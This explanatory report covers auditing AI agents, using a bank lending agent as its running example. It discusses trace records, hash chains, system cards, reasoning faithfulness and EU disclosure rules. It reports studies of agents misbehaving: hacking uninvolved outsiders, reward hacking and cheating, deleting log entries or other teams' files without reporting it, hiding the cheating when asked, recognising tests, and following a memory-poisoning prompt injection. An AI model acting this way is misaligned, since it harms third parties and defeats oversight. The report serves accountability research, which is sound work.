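The bank can tell from this record who released the file, which definition of income applied, and whether the agent stayed within its limit. It can also see that the mistake happened when the harness cut the page about the car loan. The bureau had sent the right information, and the arithmetic was correct. With the missing page, the ratio would have been 640 / 2,500 = 25.6%, and the woman would have passed.

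Entry 4 is the easiest to forget because shortening a text is not a tool call. Without that entry, the bank would see a complete report in entry 3 and a wrong figure in entry 5, and would probably blame the model.

The trace does not show why the vendor chose a nine-page limit; that reason belongs in the vendor's change records. A single trace also cannot show how many other people the limit affected. To find out, the bank would have to search its log for reports longer than nine pages and recalculate those decisions.

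Many existing traces would be less useful in a dispute because developers designed them to find bugs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that a message went out but not who authorised the recipient or who can retract the message.

### What an auditor needs

Nian and colleagues define auditability by working backwards from the verdict. An auditor should be able to conclude that a particular action, in its context, complied with a policy or violated it, that a particular party was responsible, and that the evidence is trustworthy. Each part of the verdict requires one of five properties, which they call dimensions. Their Auditability Card asks developers to describe all five publicly and adds a question about missing logs. The bank's card might look like this:

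| Dimension | Question on the card | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Which actions does the system record? | Every tool call, with what the agent sent and received |
| Lifecycle coverage | Which phases does the record cover? | Start, tool calls, shortening of documents, human reviews and end. Not failed attempts that the harness repeats |
| Policy checkability | Which policies can software check? | The 20,000-euro limit and the 35% rule. Not whether the reason given is clear |
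| Responsibility attribution | What chain of responsibility is available? | Loan officer, agent and tool. Not the person at the vendor who set the page limit |
| Evidence integrity | What protects the record from changes? | A hash chain, signed by the bank |
| (Extra question) | What happens if logs are missing? | The bank asks the credit bureau for its own record of queries |

The gap in the second row could matter. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a human approves the second attempt. If the record contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the policy.

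More logging does not necessarily help. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent complied. For example, a log without loan amounts cannot be used to check the 20,000-euro limit, however many entries it has.

They also sort the tools for achieving auditability into three classes, according to when they work, and report measurements for each.

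"Detect" tools look for problems before deployment. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings do not directly measure auditability, and their number may be too high. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when the researchers scanned the agent platform OpenClaw with a later version, it classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

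"Enforce" tools check and record each action as it happens. One such tool, Aegis, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a tool call, which is very little compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model takes to respond. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

"Recover" tools reconstruct what they can afterwards. The one in the study puts a faint statistical pattern into each agent's wording, so an auditor can estimate which agent wrote which passage even if the logs are gone. It cannot restore a field that nobody recorded. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution fell to 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

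The researchers built all three tools themselves and have not yet fully audited any system. The timing result is probably the most useful for the bank, since it suggests that concerns about speed don't justify poor record-keeping.

### Three ways to organise the record

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Minimal Explanation Packet for each decision. Before releasing a decision, the system assembles the packet and checks that its signatures are valid, its hashes match the trace, and the agent's plan agrees closely enough with what the agent did. If a check fails, the system withholds the decision and alerts a person.

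The last check compares a fairness figure with a permitted maximum. The published example includes 0.02 for gender, but a gap between men and women can't be measured from a single refusal. The figure has to come from many decisions, and the bank would need to state which ones.

The Three-Pillar framework calls for records throughout the agent's operation. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) required records of the agent's work, its contacts with people and changes in its state. The later *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* adds a fourth type, for decisions and escalations. Both papers include the same sample log from an agent that drafts emails. A language model judges when the draft is ready for approval, and the log includes the reason for that judgment. The reason is worth recording because the agent might skip the approval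 if the model judged wrongly.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-BOM, which turns the record into a graph. Its nodes represent both lasting parts, such as the model, tools and long-term memory, and passing states, such as a goal, a decision or an action. Directed edges show how nodes are related, such as "reads from", "invokes" and "delegates to", and labels give details such as how far to trust a source. An auditor starts at a suspicious point, follows the edges back to its origin and forward to its effects, then applies a rule to decide whether the path is a violation.

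In one test on OpenClaw, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted the workspace. The graph connected the deletion to the attacker's message. An ordinary trace of the second session would have contained only a command from the agent's own memory.

| Format | What it records | What it leaves out | Testing so far |
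|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Explanation Packet | One decision: the plan and rejected options, sources, tool calls, triggered rules, energy use | The example has no separate field for human approvals | None |
| Three-Pillar records | Changes of state, actions, decisions and escalations, human involvement | A fixed list of fields for each record | An illustrative email agent |
| Agent-BOM | Links between inputs, memory, decisions, tools and other agents | Low-level details, and anything the agent's software does not expose | Four staged attack scenarios, with no error rates |

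The bank could produce all three formats from one good trace. A packet would suit the woman's complaint, and the graph would help most after an attack.

### What a hash chain can prove

Anyone who can edit the log could change entry 4 to say that the harness kept all 14 pages. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry's hash covers both the new event and the previous hash:

Hᵢ = h(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

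Here eᵢ is entry i, h again stands for hashing, and ‖ for joining end to end. Changing entry 4 changes H₄, which changes H₅, and so on up to H₉. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that it stops matching the stored hashes at entry 4.

A forger with full control of the log could also recalculate every later hash, so someone outside the forger's control has to hold a recent hash. For example, the bank could send the latest hash to its auditor every evening.

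Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 invented events. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, but missed those at the final entry because no later entry depended on it. Sealing the events in batches of 100 made changes to the final entry detectable too. To detect a second, internally consistent version of the log, the researchers had to store hashes elsewhere. They used a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. If the parties already agree on an auditor, a simpler service may be cheaper.

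None of this helps with an event that never reached the log, because an entry that was never written leaves no gap in the chain (*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, 2026). Ordinary logging software loses entries, and agents have deleted their own log entries, both on request and unprompted when it raised their reward.

Zhao proves that a log alone cannot show whether it is complete. Suppose the agent makes two permitted queries to the credit bureau in one month, and the log contains both. In another month it makes the same two and a forbidden third, which is not logged. The two logs are identical and both hash chains are valid, so no test that reads only the log can tell the months apart. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

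The bank therefore needs a second record that neither the agent nor its operators write, such as the credit bureau's. If the bureau counts 1,204 queries in February and the bank's log contains 1,203, the log is missing a query. The bank should also look for entries in its own log that the bureau cannot match, which may be invented or record failed queries. One confirmed forbidden query disproves a claim that the agent follows the rules, but supporting the claim requires evidence that covers every query.

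Two other methods reduce the problem. In *HANSARD* (2026), independent recorders number the events on each channel, so a missing event leaves a visible gap. This works only for channels that someone monitors. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines systems that do not act until they have safely stored the record. This would suit the lending agent, since an applicant can usually wait a few minutes while the log recovers. In emergency care, the delay could be worse than a missing entry. Recording first can also produce entries for actions that never ran, so the log needs a second entry recording each action's outcome.

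Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how many log entries are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. In the same way, if one log contains 90 actions, another contains 80, and 72 appear in both, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. The two logs contain 98 different actions between them, so both probably missed about two. The formula assumes that the logs lose entries independently, but one network failure could affect both. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, the interval calculated from two such logs covered the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The method also needed a record of the end state, which for the bank would be the contents of the loan database.

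### Tasks that pass between agents and companies

Cheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that orders food and fails to account for a customer's allergy. The customer may have been unclear, the agent may have passed the order on incorrectly, the model may have left the allergy out of a summary, or a restaurant worker may not have checked. To assign responsibility, an investigator needs a record from each stage.

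The lending agent's records are also scattered. The vendor may hold the harness's log, while the model developer and the credit bureau each keep their own. If a second agent writes the refusal letters, it may have a separate log too. To connect these records, every entry about the same application should carry the same case number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the record of each handover also include the identities of both agents, the task that prompted it, the permissions passed on and the outcome.

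Summaries can destroy this information. *SARC* (2026) points out that when a workflow reduces several agents' work to "the agent decided", a reader can no longer tell an agent's own decision from one delegated to it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) says the trace should also show which agent combined which results. That would matter if the letter-writing agent merged the lending agent's refusal with a fraud warning and gave the applicant a reason that appeared in neither.

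Companies may also dispute whether one of them requested a task. Suppose the bank's agent asks another firm's agent to verify a freelance contract. If only the other firm signs the record, a thief with that firm's signing key could invent requests from the bank. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that both sides sign, so the thief would need the bank's key as well. The signatures prove who sent what, but not that the verification was correct.

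*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping these records coherent. The bank's vendor may run that software, so the bank's contract with the vendor should cover case numbers, access to logs and how long each company keeps the logs.

### Privacy and storage

The woman's trace includes her earnings, her debts and a 14-page credit report. A log of every application would be valuable to thieves and tempting to curious employees.

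Storage is a smaller problem. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a fully protected entry took up 512 bytes and a plain one 272. At nine protected entries per application, 100,000 applications would need about 460 megabytes. The saved reports and model inputs would need much more, but a bank can afford the storage.

A tamper-evident log makes the privacy problem worse, because its purpose is to prevent deletion. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) observes that such logs concentrate sensitive data in the part of the system that is hardest to change. The bank could replace everything with hashes, but then software could no longer check most rules against the log. It could instead encrypt everything and keep the key, but then the party under audit would control the evidence.

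Logging can itself break privacy rules. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, keeping a log counts as processing personal data. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for logging too much about people's requests to have their data deleted.

Nian and colleagues reply that organisations should still keep records but design them with privacy in mind. That seems right, but they admit they have not established which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

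Redaction is the simplest method. The lending agent doesn't need the woman's phone number, so the harness can remove it before saving the text. But the harness shouldn't remove too much. If it had redacted page 11 of the credit report, the loan officer could not have found the error.

Another option is to limit who can read the traces and how long the bank keeps them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that officers see only their own traces, engineers see only technical data, auditors see everything, and the system logs who reads what. It also suggests keeping the structure of a trace for the legal period and deleting the content sooner. The bank should still keep the content until the deadline for complaints has passed, or it will be able to prove that a decision was made but not check it.

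Encryption can let a bank erase content without invalidating the hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the encrypted content separately and put only its hash and some basic details in the chain. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only the keys for those three. To erase content, the bank destroys its key. Their design, though, derives every event key in a batch from one batch key, so deleting a single event's key doesn't erase the content, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. A bank could avoid this by generating an independent random key for each application. Whether destroying a key counts as deletion under the GDPR depends partly on whether the remaining details could still identify the person.

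## Test results and the agent's own account of its reasons

A trace exists only once the agent has acted, so the bank and its regulator have to rely on test results before the lending agent goes into service. Afterwards, the quickest explanation of any refusal is the one the agent writes itself. Companies can offer test results and the agent's explanations as evidence of how it behaves, but both are weaker evidence than they seem.

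### What an agent's system card adds

A system card is a developer's published report on the testing and risks of a model or agent. Its safety claims usually rest on test scores. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of tests somebody built (Anthropic, *Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026), so the claim is only as sound as those tests.

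The developer of the bank's model has never seen the bank's prompt or tools, so a card for the lending agent would contain different information from the developer's model card.

| | System card for the model | System card for the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers ran | The model in the developer's own harness | Version 2.3 of the agent, with the bank's prompt, tools and permissions |
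| Typical tasks | Dangerous requests, coding, general prompt injections | Loan applications, including freelancers, long credit reports and documents with hidden instructions |
| What counts as a failure | A harmful answer or action | A wrong refusal, a large loan without approval, a query about the wrong person |
| When the results expire | When the developer changes the model | When anyone changes the model, prompt, tools or harness |

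The model's card cannot replace the agent's card, because the same model can be much easier to attack in one harness than in another.

### The rule of three

Suppose the vendor reports that the agent handled 300 test applications without a wrong refusal. An agent that wrongly refuses 1 in 100 applications on average would still have about a 5% chance of this result, so the true failure rate may not be zero.

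If the agent fails with probability p on each test, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

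| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in 10,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the bank cannot conclude that from 300 clean tests. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The rule also applies to each group separately. If only 30 of the 300 applicants were freelancers, the agent could still wrongly refuse up to 10% of freelancers.

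The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Running the same 300 applications every week for ten weeks doesn't amount to 3,000 independent tests, because it adds no new kinds of applicant.

It also assumes that somebody notices every failure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) says that researchers usually detect cheating by agents through human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. If the vendor's grader misses half of the wrong refusals, 300 clean tests rule out only rates above about 2%. Efroni builds loopholes into the tasks so that software can tell when an agent uses one. The vendor could similarly let the test agent mark a credit check as done without querying the bureau, then compare the checks marked as done with the queries made.

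### When tests differ from real use

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real cases. If every test application came with a credit report of nine pages or fewer, the harness would never cut a page. The agent could then pass all 300 tests, and any number of similar ones, and still wrongly refuse the woman with the 14-page report.

An agent's surroundings can affect its behavior as much as its tasks do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents cheated.

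The behaviour also carried over to a fresh problem with no record of teammates' submissions. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A vendor that tests the lending agent alone could therefore badly underestimate how often it cheats once it can read what other agents have done.

### Agents that recognise a test

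An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered this problem while investigating a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during one of AISI's hacking tests, tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The project's maintainer had no connection with the test. In nine of AISI's 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The incident was separate from those in Anthropic's own tests.

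Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such behaviour is (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each scenario gave the model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model attacked an outsider instead.

| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
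|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

By the rule of three, Opus 5.5's clean result over 300 runs is consistent with a rate of up to 1%. The limit may be closer to 3%, because the runs covered 100 scenarios three times each, and repeats of the same scenario may give similar results.

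The bigger uncertainty is whether the newer models knew what the researchers were testing. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but the more recent Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence whether those models are better aligned or just better at recognising a test.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse than it would in deployment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on a real network, though its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

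*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training merely taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks the company reports.

The lending agent might recognise a test if every invented applicant had a round income and a tidy file. The vendor could base its test files on real applications with the identities removed. The bank could also have loan officers recheck a random sample of live decisions and compare the error rate with the one on the system card.

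### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark, which covers 20 models, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

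GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models and from 16.6% to 44.1% for four open-weight models. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Small gaps in this ranking may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to be due to chance. The order also depends on the hazard, as Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injections.

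The tracker could help the bank rule out a model that cheats half the time. It is weak evidence about the lending agent, because none of the tests used the bank's prompt, tools or applications. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the benchmark harder to game but prevents outsiders from judging how closely the scenarios resemble their own work. According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds the public tests itself under written rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay it for private ones.

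### What makes written reasoning faithful

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lending agent built on such a model explains each decision twice, once in its chain of thought, which the bank may not be allowed to keep, and once in a short justification for the applicant.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if it accurately reflects the factors that drove the output. An explanation can be true and still unfaithful. Suppose the agent refuses a loan to a man whose debt ratio is 33%, just within the bank's limit, and cites his irregular earnings. His earnings are irregular, but the agent would have approved the loan if his file had not contained a note in which a branch manager calls him unreliable.

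Nobody can look up a model's real reasons, so researchers introduce a possible reason by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers measure faithfulness by checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic used this method in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both now well out of date. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that faithfulness was as low as 25% for some types of hint.

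Later results vary by model and by which text the researchers read. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in its reasoning 93.0% of the time but never in its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. If the lending agent ran on a model like these, its reasoning would probably mention the manager's note, but its letter to the applicant probably would not. Hints that applied social pressure, as the note does, led to less faithful reasoning than hints about breaking rules.

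The percentages also depend on the grader. *Lie to Me* reports overall faithfulness of 69.7% with one automatic grader and 82.6% with another. A vendor that advertises faithful explanations should therefore disclose how it measured faithfulness.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning steps were 96% as similar as when the answers agreed, and usually only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did. An auditor who reads a sensible argument for a refusal should therefore ask whether nearly the same argument could have led to an approval.

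### When a model's answers and actions come apart

AISI also replayed the July incident to compare what models said about an action with what they did. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the work, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe the experiments.

On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. At each of nine levels of information, they ran 25 continuations of up to 50 turns, with a simulator without internet access supplying the tools' responses. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

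With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of its task. But even with 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which may have recognised the test. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

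Many of the models' justifications were also poor. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to carry on. The researchers think this was probably a form of motivated reasoning.

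Questioning an agent afterwards is not much more reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that, in another set of AISI tests, all five models cheated on hacking tasks and most would not admit it when asked.

The replays all involved hacking exercises, so they do not show how large the gap would be in lending. Still, the bank should not accept an agent's correct answers about its rules as evidence that it follows them. The vendor could ask the agent whether it may query the credit bureau about an applicant's husband, then give it an application that would be easier to assess with that query.

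### Why reviewers should still read the reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to verify a model's written reasoning, but they call that reasoning crucial to understanding the incident. The written reasoning also revealed a difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, which both scored 0% because they never tried to deliver an attack in the 100 scenarios. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles were smaller, which nobody could have guessed from its score alone.

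An agent's reasoning is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the lending agent writes that the manager's note weighed against the man, the bank has good grounds to investigate. If it mentions only his earnings, the note may still have decided the case. Race affected the emergency-care decisions in the same way, although none of the written rationales mentioned it. A reviewer who trusts the reasoning may even be worse off. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model had justified it with invalid reasoning.

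Even an unfaithful explanation can expose a mistake if it contains claims that people can check. If a letter cites debts of 950 euros a month, including 310 for a car loan, the woman can object that she has repaid the car loan, and the loan officer can look for that loan in the bureau's report. They could not do this if the letter cited only "insufficient creditworthiness".

The bank can also test a stated reason by rerunning the man's application several times with the manager's note and several times without it, changing nothing else. If removing the note turns most of the refusals into approvals, his irregular earnings were not the deciding reason, and the bank should correct the letter and review the decision.

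## Telling people and other systems that an agent is acting

Traces, test results and explanations help only people who know that an agent was involved. A rejected loan applicant who thinks a person made the decision has no reason to ask for the agent's records.

Suppose the bank also has the lending agent email applicants' clients to confirm their freelance contracts. A client who receives such an email needs to know that an AI system wrote it, which agent it was, and who authorised the question. These are separate facts, and the first isn't enough for the client to decide whether to answer, since a fraudster seeking business information could also truthfully say that an AI wrote his email.

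EU law requires an agent to reveal that it is an AI. European Commission guidelines add that it should reveal whom it is acting for. Neither requires it to identify which particular agent it is, although engineers are developing ways for agents to do this.

### When Article 50 requires a notice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The vendor therefore has this duty if it sells the lending agent as its own product, and the bank has it if it commissioned the agent and runs it under the bank's name.

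According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an interaction has to be a two-way exchange in which the AI takes part directly, which excludes systems that only supply a decision in the background. A loan applicant who submits a form and later receives a decision never exchanges messages with the lending agent, so Article 50(1) probably gives her no right to a notice, though separate duties for high-risk systems cover such decisions. If a second agent writes the refusal and can answer her reply, its first message needs a notice. No notice is needed if a loan officer properly reviews and sends the message, but the mere possibility of a review is not enough.

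Each person must receive a notice at the start of their first interaction with the system, and one prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more easily misled, such as in financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

Providers can choose the form of the notice, within limits. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and "Services on this website use AI" is too general. Calling the agent an "assistant" is too vague because humans can be assistants too. A hidden watermark does not count as a notice either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that Article 50 separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content that people will see, but not on an agent's intermediate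 steps.

Providers can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. This probably covers an internal tool for trained loan officers, but not a chatbot open to all the bank's customers. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. It does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so an AI that answers the bank's fraud hotline must identify itself.

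National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The EU's AI Office is responsible mainly where one company provides both the system and its underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the guidelines add for agents

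The Act does not explicitly mention agents, but the guidelines apply Article 50(1) to any agent that can interact with people during its task, for example by making a booking or negotiating a contract. The agent should disclose that it is an AI and identify the person on whose behalf it acts. The email to the freelancer's client might begin, "I am an AI agent writing for the bank's consumer lending department."

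When a vendor cannot predict whom an agent will contact, it should build the agent to disclose that it is an AI agent wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, including someone responding on a company's behalf. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports results.

These additions stretch the text of the law. Article 50(1) covers systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", and Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, observes that "capable" is a broader test than "intended". The duty to reveal who is behind the agent also seems to rest on the guidelines, because Article 50(1) only requires that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A provider that ignored the additions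 would be taking a legal risk, but not clearly breaking the law.

The date the guidelines took effect is also slightly unclear. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved only their content. They would apply only from formal adoption, which was to follow once all the translations were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted. It offers them in every official EU language except Romanian, but the only date it gives for them is 20 July, when they were published. Formal adoption has therefore probably happened, though the duty in the Act did not depend on it.

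### When an agent deals only with a machine

When the lending agent queries the credit bureau's database, no person receives the message, so Article 50(1) requires no notice. Lexgo explains that the duty does apply if the exchange is part of a chain that reaches a person. For example, if the lending agent asks another firm's agent to verify a contract and that agent telephones the client, the client should learn that an AI is calling and whom it is calling for.

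The exemption covers only the notice. AAIF, a foundation that promotes open standards for agents, points out that an agent communicating only with machines may still be subject to duties because it processes personal data or serves a high-risk purpose. Article 50(1) does not help the bureau find out who is asking for someone's credit history, so the bureau needs technical means to do that.

### Identifiers and signed requests

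An agent identifier shows whether an agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. Chan and colleagues describe it as a more general form of watermark, because it can accompany a payment or a database query as well as a text. An identifier also helps investigators match the bureau's record of queries with the bank's log. Identification is harder when agents create other agents, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had done so.

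A plain-text identifier doesn't prove who sent a request, because anyone can copy it. One example is the user-agent string, a line in each web request that names the program sending it. The glossary entry *Web Bot Auth* calls such strings forgeable. A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge, and the RFC Editor's *RFC 9421 on HTTP Message Signatures* (2024) announced a general standard for signing web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, adapt that standard to bots and agents. Their protocol is still a draft, which expires on 5 March 2027.

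A signed query to the credit bureau would work like this:

1. The bank creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its website.
2. Before a query leaves the bank, the harness signs chosen parts of it with the private key. It then adds a list of the signed parts, the signature, and the place where the bureau can find the public key.
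3. The bureau checks that the signature has not expired. Everruns' *Request Signing*, a guide from an agent platform, suggests allowing for clocks that differ by up to five minutes.
4. The bureau fetches the public key, reconstructs the signed text from the query and checks the signature against it.

If the check succeeds, the query came from someone who has the bank's private key, and nobody has changed the signed parts. The sender chooses which parts to sign, as the software company TinyFish explains. If the bank signed the bureau's address but not the applicant's name, an attacker who intercepted the query could substitute another name. The bureau should therefore reject any query whose signature does not cover its full contents.

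A valid signature does not make a query legitimate. If a prompt injection leads the lending agent to query the bureau about an applicant's ex-husband, the harness will sign that query like any other. The signature may also not identify the agent, because the bank could use one key for a thousand agents. Giving each agent its own key would show the bureau which agent sent a query, and would let the bank cancel one agent's key without stopping the rest.

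### What an A2A Agent Card adds

Before the lending agent asks another firm's agent to verify a freelance contract, it can download that agent's A2A Agent Card to check that the other agent lists contract verification as a skill and to find out how to log in.

The firm writes the card itself, so a fraudster could advertise a verification service that confirms every contract. A signature on the card would show only who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The card also cannot show who authorised a particular task, because it describes the agent in general.

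### Checking what a person allowed

Authority is the subject of a briefing by Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, for organisations that receive requests from other people's agents. Suppose the woman who wanted 12,000 euros has an agent of her own. She permits it to apply for a personal loan of up to that amount before the end of December. When it contacts the bank, the bank's software asks three questions:

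- **Who sent the request?** The software verifies the digital signature of the company that runs the agent.
- **What did the person allow?** The permission must cover this exact action, and the woman must not have cancelled it. A request for 15,000 euros fails, as does any request in January.
- **Is the request within the bank's own limits?** Before anything unusual or irreversible, such as paying the loan into a new account, the bank asks the woman herself to confirm.

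If the request passes, the bank carries it out and sends her a receipt, so she can see and challenge what the agent did in her name. Otherwise, the bank refuses and gives a reason.

The permission is the hardest part to build. It requires turning a person's instruction into clear limits that another organisation can check, which Loosemore considers a new problem. A cap of 12,000 euros is easy to check, but an instruction such as "find me a decent loan" is not. Early schemes for payments suggest the approach can work, although Loosemore does not know whether it will suit benefits, health or housing.

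Loosemore's diagram of the checks includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but the briefing also warns that many agents will have no signature because they use the customer's own browser or app. The bank may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer. A strict rule would block agents that declare themselves but cannot sign, while admitting agents that declare nothing. The bank's own limits are therefore the most important protection, since they apply whether a person or a program is clicking.

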